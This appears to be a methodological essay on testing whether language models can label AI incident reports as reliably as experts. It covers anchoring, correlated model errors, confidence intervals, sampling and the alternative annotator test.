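Researchers should calculate the human baseline from the labels that experts chose before discussing them. In the study by Reese and colleagues, two raters independently answered seven yes-or-no questions about each of 64 replies, or 448 questions in all, and reached a kappa of 0.80. They then discussed their disagreements and agreed on a consensus label for each. A kappa calculated after such a discussion cannot serve as a baseline, because two raters who have settled all their differences will always have a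 kappa of 1.

When experts discuss a disagreement, they should point to the passage in the report and the rule in the codebook that support their choice. This helps to separate slips, such as an overlooked sentence, from real differences in interpretation. A third expert can decide the cases that remain open. The model's output should not be used to settle disagreements, because the reference labels would then no longer be independent of the model. It also helps to have another expert review some reports on which the first two agreed, since two people can make the same mistake.

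A dataset should keep each expert's original label alongside the consensus label, with the codebook version and the reason for any change. The consensus label alone does not show whether the experts agreed from the start. Readers need the original labels to tell whether a model missed an obvious case or made the less serious error of choosing a label the experts narrowly rejected. Other researchers can also use the original labels to recalculate the human baseline with a different statistic.

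Established databases follow parts of this protocol. Two annotators independently classified every incident under CSETv0, colleagues reviewed the annotations, and a random selection went through a further quality check. The AI Incident Database's description of this process includes no agreement figures, so readers cannot tell how often the two annotators differed.

### Anchoring: what happens when people review a model's labels

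When experts review labels, they see each report with the model's label next to it and mark the label as right or wrong. This seems to take less work than blind labeling, but it has two problems as a substitute.

Even a perfectly careful expert will agree with a model more often when reviewing its labels than when labeling blind, because the expert can accept a category they would not have chosen. Suppose that 60 of 100 reports have one defensible category and 40 have two. Suppose also that the model always picks a defensible category, and that an expert who labels blind is equally likely to pick either of the two. The expert will match the model on about 80 reports. If the same expert is asked whether the model's labels are acceptable, they will say yes to all 100. Both figures are correct, but only the 80% can be compared with agreement between two experts who labeled blind.

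The second problem is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees, particularly if it is plausible. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured its effect in a preregistered experiment in which 410 online workers labeled excerpts from community conversations. The main set had 200 excerpts from discussions in New York about health and vaccination, with 20 possible labels. Five people labeled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it.

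One group worked without suggestions. Other groups saw labels suggested by GPT-4, shown as plain text, as text marked as coming from AI, or already highlighted in the form. The human majority chose 40% of GPT-4's labels in the group without suggestions and 81% to 87% in the groups with them, depending on the format. The share rose even when people were told that the suggestions came from AI.

The researchers then graded GPT-4 against both sets of human labels using the F1 score, which for a single label equals agreement on positive cases. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the people who had worked alone and 0.79 against those who had seen its suggestions, although its own labels were the same in both comparisons. An evaluator with only the second set would have greatly overestimated the model's performance.

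Anchoring also changed what the labels showed about the conversations. People who worked alone found four excerpts in which someone based a vaccination decision on data. People who saw GPT-4's suggestions as text found 19. In an incident database, a similar shift could make a rare cause look like one of the most common.

Showing reviewers the model's labels can also raise their agreement with each other, because they move toward the same suggestions. Five people unanimously chose only 8% of GPT-4's labels when they worked without its suggestions, but 38% when the form highlighted those labels in advance. High agreement among reviewers therefore does not rule out that they followed the model.

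The workers did not seem to be careless either. They failed simple comprehension checks about as often with suggestions as without, and they took no less time, but they reported more confidence in their answers with suggestions. The labels were subjective and the participants were not experts, so the effect may be smaller among accident investigators, a question Schroeder and colleagues leave open. Until someone tests it, researchers have little reason to risk showing experts the model's answers, since blind labeling only requires hiding them.

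Expert review of model labels can't supply the reference labels for a test of the model, but it is still useful in routine work. It can catch obvious errors, and an organization may care only that each label is defensible.

### How the ROGUE-AI study labeled 253 incidents

*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, November 2026) shows how several checks on the same labels can differ in value. The researchers, who call their system ROGUE-AI, collected 253 incidents involving AI agents, programs in which a language model takes actions such as deleting files or sending payments. Each incident received labels on six dimensions, including its root cause and whether an adversary was involved.

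Two models from different companies, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, labeled the incidents independently. Both received a summary record of each incident and the annotation guide, which contained definitions and rules for close cases. For example, deleting the wrong database counts as "wrong target" even if the user's instructions were unclear. In these respects the procedure was better than that of the incident-response study, whose prompt left out the definitions.

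Kappa between the two models ranged from 0.65 (whether a decision by the agent caused the harm) to 0.88 (the type of adversary). These values measure only how consistently the two models applied the guide to the same summaries.

The models disagreed on at least one dimension for 134 incidents, more than half. That rate is compatible with high agreement on each dimension, since two raters who agree 90% of the time on each of six unrelated questions will differ on at least one for 47% of incidents. A third model, GPT-5.6-luna, labeled the disputed incidents, and the majority determined the final label. In 22 cases all three models gave different values, so another model pass applied the guide's tie-break rules and one of the researchers made the final decision.

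The third model adjudicates only the incidents on which the first two disagree, so this procedure cannot find an error that both make, such as misreading a summary in the same way. Nearly half of the incidents had no disagreement and therefore received no adjudication.

One of the researchers read 30 randomly chosen incidents and agreed with the final adversary and root-cause labels in all of them. This was the only human check on labels that the models had settled. Random sampling was a good choice because it could include incidents on which the models had agreed. However, the researcher was part of the project, and the study does not describe the check as blind. If the researcher could see the labels, the result shows that someone familiar with the guide found them acceptable, which is weaker than showing that this person would have chosen them.

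In the last check, a model that could not see the existing labels relabeled the 72 incidents that had caused real-world harm. It matched the final labels on whether there was an attacker in 66 incidents (kappa 0.68) and on the root cause in 55 (kappa 0.70). The first kappa is lower despite the higher agreement because 62 of the 72 incidents had no attacker.

This blind check was not independent, because the relabeling model, GPT-5.6-luna, had already helped settle the disputed incidents. Where its earlier vote decided a label, the check compares the model with itself. The agreement figures are therefore probably somewhat higher than a new model would have achieved, and they do not measure agreement with people.

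The two results for root cause are also hard to reconcile. The blind model matched 76% of the labels, and the researcher matched 100%. If the researcher had had a 76% chance of matching each label, the probability of matching all 30 would have been about 3 in 10,000. The samples differ, and a researcher may well understand the guide better than the model does. But we would also expect a gap this wide if the model was choosing labels and the researcher was approving them. Having two outside experts label the same 30 incidents blind would have provided much stronger evidence for about the same amount of reading.

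### Why agreement among models is weak evidence

Agreement between two raters is good evidence that a label is right if they make errors independently. Suppose two raters choose between two categories and each is right 80% of the time, whichever category is correct. With independent errors, they agree on 68% of reports and are both wrong on only 4%, so about 6% of the labels they agree on are wrong. If their errors instead have a correlation of 0.39, they agree more often, on 80% of reports, but about 13% of the labels they agree on are wrong, roughly double the rate with independent errors.

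That correlation comes from a study of real models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine language models from seven companies pairs of sentences and asked whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was the majority choice of 100 human annotators. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39 on the main set of 1,000 pairs. Kohli converted this into a number of independent votes with a formula from survey statistics:

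effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where k is the number of models and r is the average correlation. For nine models the result is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. Adding more models of the same kind would never take it above 2.6.

All nine models gave the same answer for 319 pairs, and 9.1% of those unanimous answers were wrong. If the models' errors had been independent, the rate would have been about 0.02%. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model.

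Some of these "errors" are probably reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences that also divided people, which would explain part of the result. But the nine models were still worth only about 2.7 votes on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of the annotators agreed. Groups of ten human labels were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes across three datasets. Kohli treated the annotators as interchangeable for that estimate, and experts who trained together might share more errors than these annotators did.

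Larger collections of models show the same pattern. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. On a second set of questions, with 349 models, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

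Using better models does not solve the problem of shared errors. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) reached the same conclusion in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, using 130 models and a different statistic. Their statistic has the same form as kappa, but its chance level is the agreement expected from two models with the same accuracies and independent errors. None of these studies used incident reports, and today's models are newer, so the exact correlations may not carry over, but the trend gives no reason to expect lower ones.

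Choosing models from different companies, as the ROGUE-AI team did, helps only a little. In Kohli's data, the average correlation was about 0.44 for models from the same company and 0.39 for models from different ones. The most strongly correlated pair, at 0.60, was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The two main labelers in ROGUE-AI were other models from these two companies, Anthropic and Google.

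A model that checks another model's work may also overrate one that resembles it. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the answers of 39 others without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from a smaller model in its own family as correct, compared with 67% for Llama-3.1-70B. Yet on the multiple-choice version of the same questions, the smaller Qwen model scored 41% and Llama scored 51%. Across all nine judges, models whose errors were more similar to the judge's received higher scores, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

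Two studies used tasks closer to incident labeling. In the experiment on community conversations, GPT-4 and the Llama model had an F1 score of 0.62 with each other, but 0.47 and 0.44 with people who had worked alone. A researcher who relied on the models' agreement with each other would have overestimated how well either matched human judgment. In the study of replies about psychosis, a majority vote of three models reached a kappa of 0.74 with the human consensus, while the best single model reached 0.75.

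Running several models is still useful for finding difficult reports. In Kohli's test, the majority label was right for 91% of the pairs on which the models all agreed, but only 63% of the others. An organization with limited expert time could send most of the disputed reports to experts, as long as it also sends a random sample of the unanimous ones. Without that sample, it would miss the errors that all the models share.

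### Consistency with itself

Self-consistency is how often a rater gives the same label when classifying the same report again. Ergai and colleagues tested it by having their 125 participants repeat the task after two weeks. Participants agreed with their own earlier labels slightly more than they agreed with each other.

Self-consistency is easy to test in a model, because it only requires running the same reports through again. If a single-choice label changes from one run to the next, at least one of the two labels is wrong or the report has no single right answer. High self-consistency is much less informative than low self-consistency, because a model that misunderstands a definition can misapply it in the same way every time and be consistently wrong on the reports that the definition covers.

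Researchers often set a model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, to zero, as both Kohli and Reese et al. did. This setting makes repeated runs nearly identical, so rewording the prompt or changing the order of the categories is a harder test of whether a label depends on the report or on incidental details of the instructions.

Some pipelines run a model several times and keep the most common label. This removes some random variation, but it helps only if the model assigns the right category more often than any other. If it assigns one particular wrong category on 60% of runs, a majority vote over five independent runs will return that category about 68% of the time.

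## What a small expert panel can show

Blind labeling takes experts a long time, so researchers often test a model on only a few reports. The pilot study behind the MIT AI Incident Tracker used ten. A sample of that size can expose a serious weakness in a model, but it can't show that the model is as good as an expert.

### The MIT AI Incident Tracker pilot

The MIT AI Risk Initiative published the pilot in June 2026. Its researchers picked ten incidents from the AI Incident Database, one from each of the seven risk domains and a second from each of the three most common. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research read the raw reports independently, following the same instructions as the model and using no outside information. They labeled each incident under five taxonomies, then discussed their differences and agreed on consensus labels. The researchers compared these with labels from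 eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4, which the tracker was using at the time.

The reviewers often disagreed with each other. Before their discussion, their weighted kappa (which gives partial credit for near misses) was 0.31 for harm severity and 0.56 for the four risk levels of the EU's AI Act.

| Taxonomy | Ratings compared | Models with the original prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harm severity | 100 (10 per incident) | Several above the human baseline, led by Haiku 4.5, Gemma 3 27B and Kimi K2.5 |
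| EU AI Act risk level | 10 | Four of eight below zero |
| Cause | 30 (3 per incident) | All eight above the human baseline |
| Risk domain | 10 | Most near the baseline, Gemini 3 Flash Preview clearly above |
| Risk subdomain | 10 | Some below the baseline, by about one incident |

Beating the severity baseline is a modest achievement, because a score of 0.31 reflects a good deal of disagreement between two people with the same instructions. The comparison was also easier for the models, because their labels were compared with a consensus, while each reviewer's labels were compared only with the other reviewer's.

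The clearest problem was the AI Act, where Sonnet 4.6, GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Gemma 3 27B all had a negative weighted kappa, meaning they agreed with the consensus less than chance would predict. The researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 to read the models' stated reasons, especially where they disagreed with the consensus, and to propose five clarifications to the prompt. They tested each clarification alone and then all five together. With all five, Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the human baseline on all five taxonomies, on the same ten incidents.

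They also ran each model three times on every incident to measure self-consistency. Opus 4.6 had the highest average, 94%, and Haiku 4.5 the lowest, 69%. Another run would probably change many of Haiku's labels, so its strong result on severity calls for some caution.

The researchers acknowledge the limits of using ten incidents and two reviewers. Where a taxonomy has one rating per incident, changing one label moves exact agreement by 0.10, and they treat differences of one or two incidents as noise. Even so, they conclude that the models' accuracy is comparable to the human baseline. The tracker's timeline page, also from the MIT AI Risk Initiative, makes a similar claim about agreement with experts. The project's main page, which still states that nobody has completed a systematic validation study, describes the evidence better.

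### What nine matches in ten can establish

Suppose a model matches the expert consensus on nine of ten randomly chosen reports. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of agreement rates for the whole collection that are reasonably compatible with this result. The textbook method takes the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Here the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 10), or 0.095, so the interval runs from 0.71 to 1.09, even though an agreement rate cannot exceed 1. If the model matches the consensus on all ten reports, the same method gives an interval of zero width.

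The Wilson interval works better. It includes every true rate t for which the observed 0.9 is within 1.96 standard errors, using the standard error that t itself implies:

|0.9 − t| ≤ 1.96 × √(t(1 − t) / 10)

For example, if t is 0.60, the standard error is 0.155 and the observed rate is 1.94 standard errors away, just inside the limit. Solving for both ends gives an interval of 0.60 to 0.98. So a model could match the experts on nine reports out of ten in this sample and still have a true disagreement rate of about 40%.

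Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested methods for calculating confidence intervals on simulated data with known true rates. Even with 100 questions, the textbook 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Wilson's method or a simple Bayesian one.

When every label matches, the lower bound is the true agreement rate, t, at which a run of matches that long would have a probability of only 2.5%. For 20 matches, t²⁰ = 0.025, so t is about 0.83. For 30 matches, t is about 0.88. Wilson's method gives 0.84 and 0.89. The ROGUE-AI researcher who accepted all 30 labels they checked could therefore still have rejected about 12% of the labels in a larger sample.

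### Twenty identical labels in *Evaluation Blindness*

In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) sorted 50 failures of deployed AI systems into six classes, such as infrastructure failures and safety and compliance failures. An engineer at Meta then labeled 20 of the incidents from the class definitions and incident descriptions, without seeing Bajaj's labels. The two chose the same class for all 20, so kappa was 1.00. Bajaj calls this strong evidence that experts can apply the taxonomy consistently.

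The blind procedure is a strength, and the engineer marked four incidents as ambiguous before choosing the same class as Bajaj. But with only 20 matches, the lower bound for exact agreement is 0.83. Agreement expected by chance was 0.21, so the corresponding kappa is (0.83 − 0.21) / (1 − 0.21), or about 0.79.

The panel provides much less evidence about each class. The 20 incidents covered five of the six classes, because the sixth contained only composite cases that Bajaj constructed. An even split over five classes would produce a chance agreement of 0.20, so the sample probably had about four incidents per class. Four matches out of four give a lower confidence bound of only 0.40 on the agreement rate.

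Rating more incidents would not remove the other limits. One of the two raters wrote the definitions, and the other, as Bajaj discloses, wrote a paper on AI failures that Bajaj cites. The descriptions could also have made the task easier. In one borderline case, both raters chose the class that matched the cause named in the description. Experts who had to find the cause in court documents or news articles might agree less often.

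### The margin of error on kappa

Kappa is less certain than exact agreement because it divides by the room left above chance. Cohen's approximation treats the chance agreement E as a fixed number. Exact agreement A is a proportion, with a standard error of √(A(1 − A) / N) for N reports. Kappa is (A − E) / (1 − E), so its standard error is that of A divided by (1 − E):

standard error of kappa ≈ √(A(1 − A) / N) / (1 − E)

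With A = 0.8 and E = 0.5, kappa is 0.60 and its standard error is 0.8 / √N. The 95% margin of error is therefore about 1.57 / √N.

| Reports | Exact agreement of 0.8: Wilson interval | Kappa of 0.60: margin |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.49 to 0.94 | ± 0.50 |
| 50 | 0.67 to 0.89 | ± 0.22 |
| 300 | 0.75 to 0.84 | ± 0.09 |

With ten reports, the interval for kappa runs from 0.10 to 1.10. The upper end is above kappa's maximum of 1, a sign that the approximation is unreliable with so few reports.

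Cesana and Antonelli (2026), in *Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations*, consider Cohen's formula suitable only for rough planning. A later formula by Fleiss, Cohen and Everitt uses every cell of the table of counts. The two formulas agree in the balanced example but can differ considerably for a rare category. For the rare category in the invented collection of 200 reports, where kappa was 0.26, Cohen's formula gives a margin of 0.45 and the later one gives 0.32. With either margin, the data can't distinguish moderate agreement from agreement no better than chance.

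Rearranging the formula gives the number of reports needed for a chosen margin. In the balanced example, a margin of 0.10 requires (1.96 × 0.8 / 0.10)², or 246 reports. But the actual margin depends on the labels the experts choose, and Cesana and Antonelli point out that a study planned this way reaches its target only about half the time. They recommend planning for enough reports to make the chance of reaching the target at least 80%.

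These margins also affect which verbal label a kappa value should get. Gwet (2018), in *An Evaluation of the Impact of Design*, considers a coefficient of 0.67, which Landis and Koch would call substantial. If its standard error is 0.15, the probability that the true value is substantial or better is about 67%. Gwet would therefore call it moderate, the highest category that the true value has at least a 95% probability of reaching.

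### The bootstrap

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty without a special formula, which makes it useful for weighted kappa or the Jaccard index. A computer draws a new sample of the same size from the labeled reports, putting each report back after drawing it, so some reports appear several times and others are absent. It calculates the statistic for that sample, then repeats both steps thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results form the 95% confidence interval.

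The bootstrap is limited because it can only reuse the reports already in the sample. For nine matches in ten, the bootstrap interval is 0.70 to 1.00, so its lower end is well above the Wilson interval's 0.60. For ten matches in ten, every new sample is also perfect, so the interval has no width. The bootstrap is reasonable with a hundred varied reports, but it can't make up for having only ten.

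Other methods also perform poorly with small samples. In Gwet's simulations with ten subjects, 95% confidence intervals contained the true coefficient only about 81% of the time. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, warn that standard intervals are unreliable with two raters and fewer than 30 patients.

One response is to omit kappa, as *Dementia service readiness in Pakistan* does for its 36 ratings because its researchers thought the figure would be more likely to mislead than to inform. Publishing the raw counts with an interval seems better, since readers can then see the disagreements and how little so few ratings establish.

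### Why 100 severity ratings are not 100 observations

The pilot's 100 severity ratings come from the same ten incidents as its ten risk levels, with each incident rated for ten types of harm. Ratings of the same incident partly repeat each other, because a model and an expert may disagree on several types of harm for the same reason, such as a report that is vague about what happened. The 100 ratings therefore provide less evidence than 100 independent ratings would.

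Survey statisticians measure this repetition with the intraclass correlation, ρ. It is 0 when two ratings of the same incident are no more alike than ratings of different incidents, and 1 when they are identical. With m ratings per incident, the variance of the average is larger than for independent ratings by a factor known as the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

The 1 is each rating's own variance, and the second term comes from that rating's correlation with the other m − 1 ratings of the same incident. The effective sample size is the number of ratings divided by the design effect. For the pilot's 100 ratings, the effective sample size would be 100 if ρ were 0, about 36 if ρ were 0.2, 18 if it were 0.5, and 10 if it were 1.

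*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured this effect on mathematics problems generated from templates. Across samples of 100 problems, a model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the problems came from ten templates with ten variants each. In the ten-template case, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time. Bootstrapping whole templates instead of single problems raised that to 85%, still below the intended 95%.

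The correlation in those problems was very high, about 0.74. In a benchmark of coding tasks that Qiu also examined, tasks from the same software project had a correlation of only about 0.04. A correlation that low would give the pilot an effective sample of about 75 severity ratings. Determining which case is closer to the pilot requires calculating ρ from the pilot's own ratings. The safe procedure is to resample whole incidents, keeping all ten ratings of each together, and to report the number of incidents alongside the number of ratings.

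### Rare categories and stratified samples

Random samples contain few examples of rare categories. If 4% of reports belong to a category, a random sample of 50 includes two of them on average, which is too few to estimate what share of the category's reports a model finds. The sample has about a 13% chance (0.96⁵⁰) of including none. Getting 20 would take a sample of about 500.

Stratified sampling reduces this work. Researchers divide the reports into groups and draw a random sample from each, taking a larger share of groups that would otherwise supply too few reports. They don't yet know the correct categories, so they can group the reports by the model's labels. They also need to sample reports that the model left out of the category, because those include the ones it missed.

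The results then need reweighting, since the sample no longer has the same mix as the collection. In an invented collection of 1,000 reports, the model puts 50 in a rare category:

| | Model puts it in | Model keeps it out |
|---|---|---|
| Reports in the collection | 50 | 950 |
| Reports that experts label | 50 | 50 |
| Reports that experts put in the category | 40 | 1 |
| Weight of each labeled report | 1 | 19 |

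In the sample, the model found 40 of the 41 reports that belong in the category, an apparent sensitivity of 98%. But the one it missed came from a group in which experts read only one report in 19, so it represents an estimated 19 missed reports in the collection. The reweighted sensitivity is 40 / (40 + 19), or 68%. Exact agreement, however, rises from 89% in the sample to 97% in the collection. Kappa must also be calculated from a reweighted table of counts.

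The 68% estimate is very uncertain because it depends on a single missed report. The Wilson interval for one report in 50 runs from 0.4% to 10.5%, so the model could have missed between 3 and 100 reports, and its sensitivity could be between 29% and 92%. The experts' next hours would be best spent reviewing more of the larger group, perhaps starting with reports that a keyword search or a second model links to the category. Those reports would form a third stratum with its own weight.

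Ignoring the weights can bias real results too. When Qiu simulated choosing software projects with equal probability regardless of size, the unweighted average score was 3 to 4 percentage points too low. Reweighting the tasks by difficulty removed most of that bias.

The MIT pilot's ten incidents were stratified by risk domain so that every domain appeared. However, four of the seven domains had only one incident, which can't show how much results vary within a domain. The pilot's agreement figures describe those ten incidents and are not estimates for the whole database.

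### More reports or more experts?

Adding reports narrows the interval around the agreement estimate and brings in more rare categories. A larger panel shows whether the first experts were typical and makes the reference labels less dependent on one person's habits.

Vanbelle and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which five obstetricians classify 20 recordings of fetal heart rate as normal or abnormal. Four of them call between six and nine recordings abnormal, while the fifth calls 12 abnormal. Pairs among the first four agree on 85% to 95% of recordings, but pairs that include the fifth agree on only 45% to 60%. A study with two of these obstetricians could therefore find excellent or poor agreement depending on whom it recruited. If the same two people read 2,000 recordings, the study would measure their agreement very precisely, but it wouldn't show whether other obstetricians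 would agree with them.

Gwet likewise says that any two-rater coefficient describes only the two people who took part. To generalize to other experts, researchers need to recruit several from the relevant profession and include the variation between them in the margin of error. The MIT pilot had one pair of reviewers, so its baselines of 0.31 and 0.56 could have been quite different with another pair.

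If the only aim is a narrower interval around the agreement estimate, adding reports usually takes fewer labels than adding experts. Vanbelle and colleagues calculated how many recordings a study would need to estimate an agreement of 0.80 to within 0.05 either way. Three observers would need 144 recordings (432 labels), while eight would need 95 (760 labels).

Research on subjective judgments can favor the opposite choice. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) finds that, on a fixed budget, comparisons between two AI models can be more reproducible with fewer items and as many as 100 responses to each. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) finds that more raters are needed when the analysis includes each rater's habits across items. For one dataset, the best number rose from 40 to 100. Those numbers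 suit questions where the range of public opinion matters, such as whether a comment is toxic. Recruiting that many accident investigators is unrealistic, and a codebook is supposed to reduce such differences in opinion.

For an incident database, a sensible compromise is to have at least three experts label the same set of reports, then divide further reports among them. The shared set shows how much the experts differ, and the further reports add precision and variety while needing only one label each.

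### Fresh reports for a revised prompt

The MIT pilot's final score is also likely to be too high as an estimate for new reports. The researchers revised the prompt after studying errors on the ten incidents, then tested the revision on the same ten. Some of the clarifications probably correct real misunderstandings of the AI Act, but others may only suit those incidents, and the test can't show which are which. A larger sample would reduce this problem but not remove it.

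Picking the best of several models adds to the problem. Suppose eight models would each match experts on 70% of reports, and their errors are independent. On ten reports, there is about a 73% chance that at least one model matches the experts on nine or more. Real models share errors, which lowers that figure, but the pilot also compared several prompts, which makes a high score by luck more likely.

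Bajaj developed the keywords for a keyword-based classifier using 50 incidents, then tested it on the same incidents. It assigned the expected class to 49 of them. Bajaj therefore describes the 98% as a measure of consistency and makes no claim about how the classifier would perform on new incidents.

The remedy is to keep practice reports and test reports separate. The test set also has to be large enough to be useful. Matching on 45 of 50 reports gives an interval of 0.79 to 0.96, which is much narrower than the 0.60 to 0.98 from nine matches in ten reports. Related reports should stay on the same side of the split. Qiu first separated mathematics problems by template and later found that many templates on both sides came from the same original questions. In an incident database, two reports of one event, or two nearly identical scams, could leak across the split in the same way.

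The MIT researchers plan to run a larger study and to hold back some human-reviewed incidents for checking the tracker as it changes. Those incidents will remain a fair test only as long as nobody uses the tracker's errors on them to revise the prompt.

A new model version needs a check even if the prompt stays the same. According to Mylius, the tracker's software in 2025 always called the latest version of Claude Sonnet, so a developer's update could have changed the labels without any change to the tracker. In the pilot, Sonnet 4.6 scored below zero on the AI Act's risk levels, while the older Sonnet 4 did not. Ten incidents are too few to prove that the newer model is worse at this task, but they give no reason to assume it is at least as good.

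Such a check needs little expert time, because the new model can classify reports that experts have already labeled. A change to the taxonomy takes more of their time. The tracker's timeline page now lists 13 categories of harm and the pilot tested ten, so experts will have to label reports for the new categories before anyone can tell how well a model applies them.

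## Testing whether a model can stand in for an expert

Studies often justify a model's labels by showing that the model agrees with experts about as well as the experts agree with each other. This standard is realistic, because if two experts differ on a third of reports, it is unreasonable to expect a model to match either expert on every report. The comparison can still mislead, because it may favor the model and because experts who barely agree set a very low standard.

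### When a model agrees with people more than they agree with each other

Popchanovska and colleagues make this argument with unusually complete data in their study of responses to AI incidents. They compared three pairs of raters on the 300 records that two annotators had labeled blind, using 32 subcategories.

| | Annotator 1 and annotator 2 | Model and annotator 1 | Model and annotator 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
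| Pooled Jaccard index | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Pooled kappa | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Identical label sets | 81 | 145 | 165 |

They conclude that the model's differences from the annotators fall within the normal range of human interpretation, so its labels are good enough for counts across thousands of records.

The published counts support part of this. The model chose 1,100 labels, of which annotator 1 also chose 941 and annotator 2 chose 1,059, so at least 900 were chosen by all three. The two annotators agreed on 931 labels, so the model missed at most 31 of those. By the same arithmetic, it chose at most 31 labels that neither annotator chose. Most of the disagreement therefore concerns labels that one annotator chose and the other left out.

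The model may agree with experts more often than they agree with each other because it makes fewer mistakes. Suppose two experts are each right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no question, a model is right 90% of the time, and all their errors are independent. The experts will agree with each other on 68% of reports, and the model will agree with each of them on 74%.

That inference fails if the errors are not independent. A model that always gave the answer of one of the two experts, picked at random, would be right 80% of the time, as they are, but would agree with each of them on 84% of reports. Real models don't copy labels this way, but one that tends to make the same mistakes as people can produce a similar result. In the incident-response study, the annotators and the model shared possible sources of error, since both worked without definitions and from the model's own lists of actions.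 The agreement figures therefore cover only the last step of the pipeline.

Agreement in some subcategories is also weaker than the pooled figures suggest. For Conflict of Interest Protections, kappa was 0.17 between the annotators and 0.21 between the model and annotator 1. The model meets the human standard here, but the annotators agreed too little for that standard to be of much use. One annotator picked three records, the other picked eight, and they had only one in common.

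Denial and defensive responses are the only subcategory in which the model agreed with annotator 1 less than annotator 2 did (kappa 0.48 versus 0.60). The annotators assigned this label to 32 and 30 records, and the model assigned it to 25. With so few records, the gap could be due to chance. But any claim about how often companies deny responsibility depends on this label, and a pooled kappa of 0.84 is very weak evidence that the model applies it reliably.

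### Texts that divide people and models alike

The strongest recent case for treating models as equal to human coders comes from political science. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) used one yes-or-no classification task from each of 14 published studies, with 100 texts per task. The three authors, all PhD students, labeled the texts independently, and 13 models labeled the same texts using the same codebooks.

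In the seven tasks where the coders agreed most, their average Krippendorff's alpha was 0.61. Every model except the oldest had an alpha between 0.47 and 0.64 with the coders. In the other seven tasks, the coders' alpha was 0.28, and the same models scored between 0.29 and 0.44.

The models also had trouble with the same texts as the coders. In the more reliable tasks, the models' average agreement with one coder was 0.89 on texts where the other two coders agreed, and 0.66 where those two differed. For one task, Nakamura and colleagues wrote a clearer codebook, which raised the coders' alpha from about 0.27 to 0.64. Several models then scored between 0.54 and 0.64. Nakamura and colleagues argue that much of the disagreement comes from ambiguous texts and rules, and that researchers should not automatically treat a mismatch with a human label as the model's error.

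That seems right for ambiguous texts, and it is a good reason to fix the codebook before testing a model. It is weaker evidence that a model can replace an expert. The coders had no training on the tasks and never discussed difficult cases, and Nakamura and colleagues state that their results do not compare models with trained experts. On the least reliable task, identifying emotive rhetoric, the coders' alpha was −0.02, so a model needed no skill to match them. A language model also helped draft the codebooks, which may have made them easier for other models to follow.

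### Why a consensus label flatters a model

Many studies, like the MIT pilot, compare the model with a consensus label but compare the experts with each other. If the consensus is always right, a model that is right 80% of the time will match it on 80% of reports, while two equally accurate experts will match each other on 68%. The model seems to be 12 points better, although all three are equally accurate. A model that is right 70% of the time would also appear to beat the human baseline, despite making 50% more errors than either expert.

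A real consensus is sometimes wrong, which reduces the advantage but does not remove it. The table shows the expected agreement on a yes-or-no question when every rater is right 80% of the time and all errors are independent.

| Comparison | Expected agreement |
|---|---|
| One expert with another | 68% |
| Model with one expert | 68% |
| Model with the majority of three experts | 74% |
| Model with a perfect consensus | 80% |
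| Expert with a majority of three that includes that expert | 84% |

The last row shows a bias in the opposite direction. An expert whose own vote helped form the majority will match it more often than an equally accurate outsider. A fair test must compare the model and the expert with the same reference, which must exclude the expert's own label.

### The alternative annotator test, step by step

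Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, built a statistical test on this principle. For a single-choice taxonomy, it works as follows:

1. Leave one expert out.
2. For each report, score the model by the share of the remaining experts who chose the same label as it did. Score the excluded expert in the same way.
3. Calculate two advantage probabilities. The model's is the share of reports on which its score is at least as high as the expert's. The expert's is the share on which the expert's score is at least as high as the model's. Ties count for both.
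4. Subtract an allowance, called epsilon, from the expert's advantage probability, because a model's labels are cheaper than an expert's.
5. Test whether the model's advantage probability is significantly higher than this reduced figure. If it is, the model "wins" against that expert.
6. Repeat the steps for every expert and correct the results for the number of tests.
7. Calculate the winning rate, which is the share of experts against whom the model wins. The model passes if the rate is at least 0.5.

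Step 5 uses a paired t-test. Each report gets a difference of 1 if the expert scored higher, −1 if the model did, and 0 if they tied. The test statistic is

t = (average difference − epsilon) / (s / √n)

where s is the standard deviation of the differences and n is the number of reports. A sufficiently negative value counts as a win for the model.

Suppose three experts and a model label 60 reports. Compared with the first expert, the model scores higher on six reports, the expert scores higher on nine, and they tie on 45. The model's advantage probability is 51/60, or 0.85, and the expert's is 54/60, or 0.90. The average difference is 0.05 in the expert's favor, with a standard deviation of about 0.5. With an epsilon of 0.2,

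t = (0.05 − 0.2) / (0.5 / √60) ≈ −2.3

which gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.012. The model wins, even though the expert was slightly closer to the other two experts than the model was.

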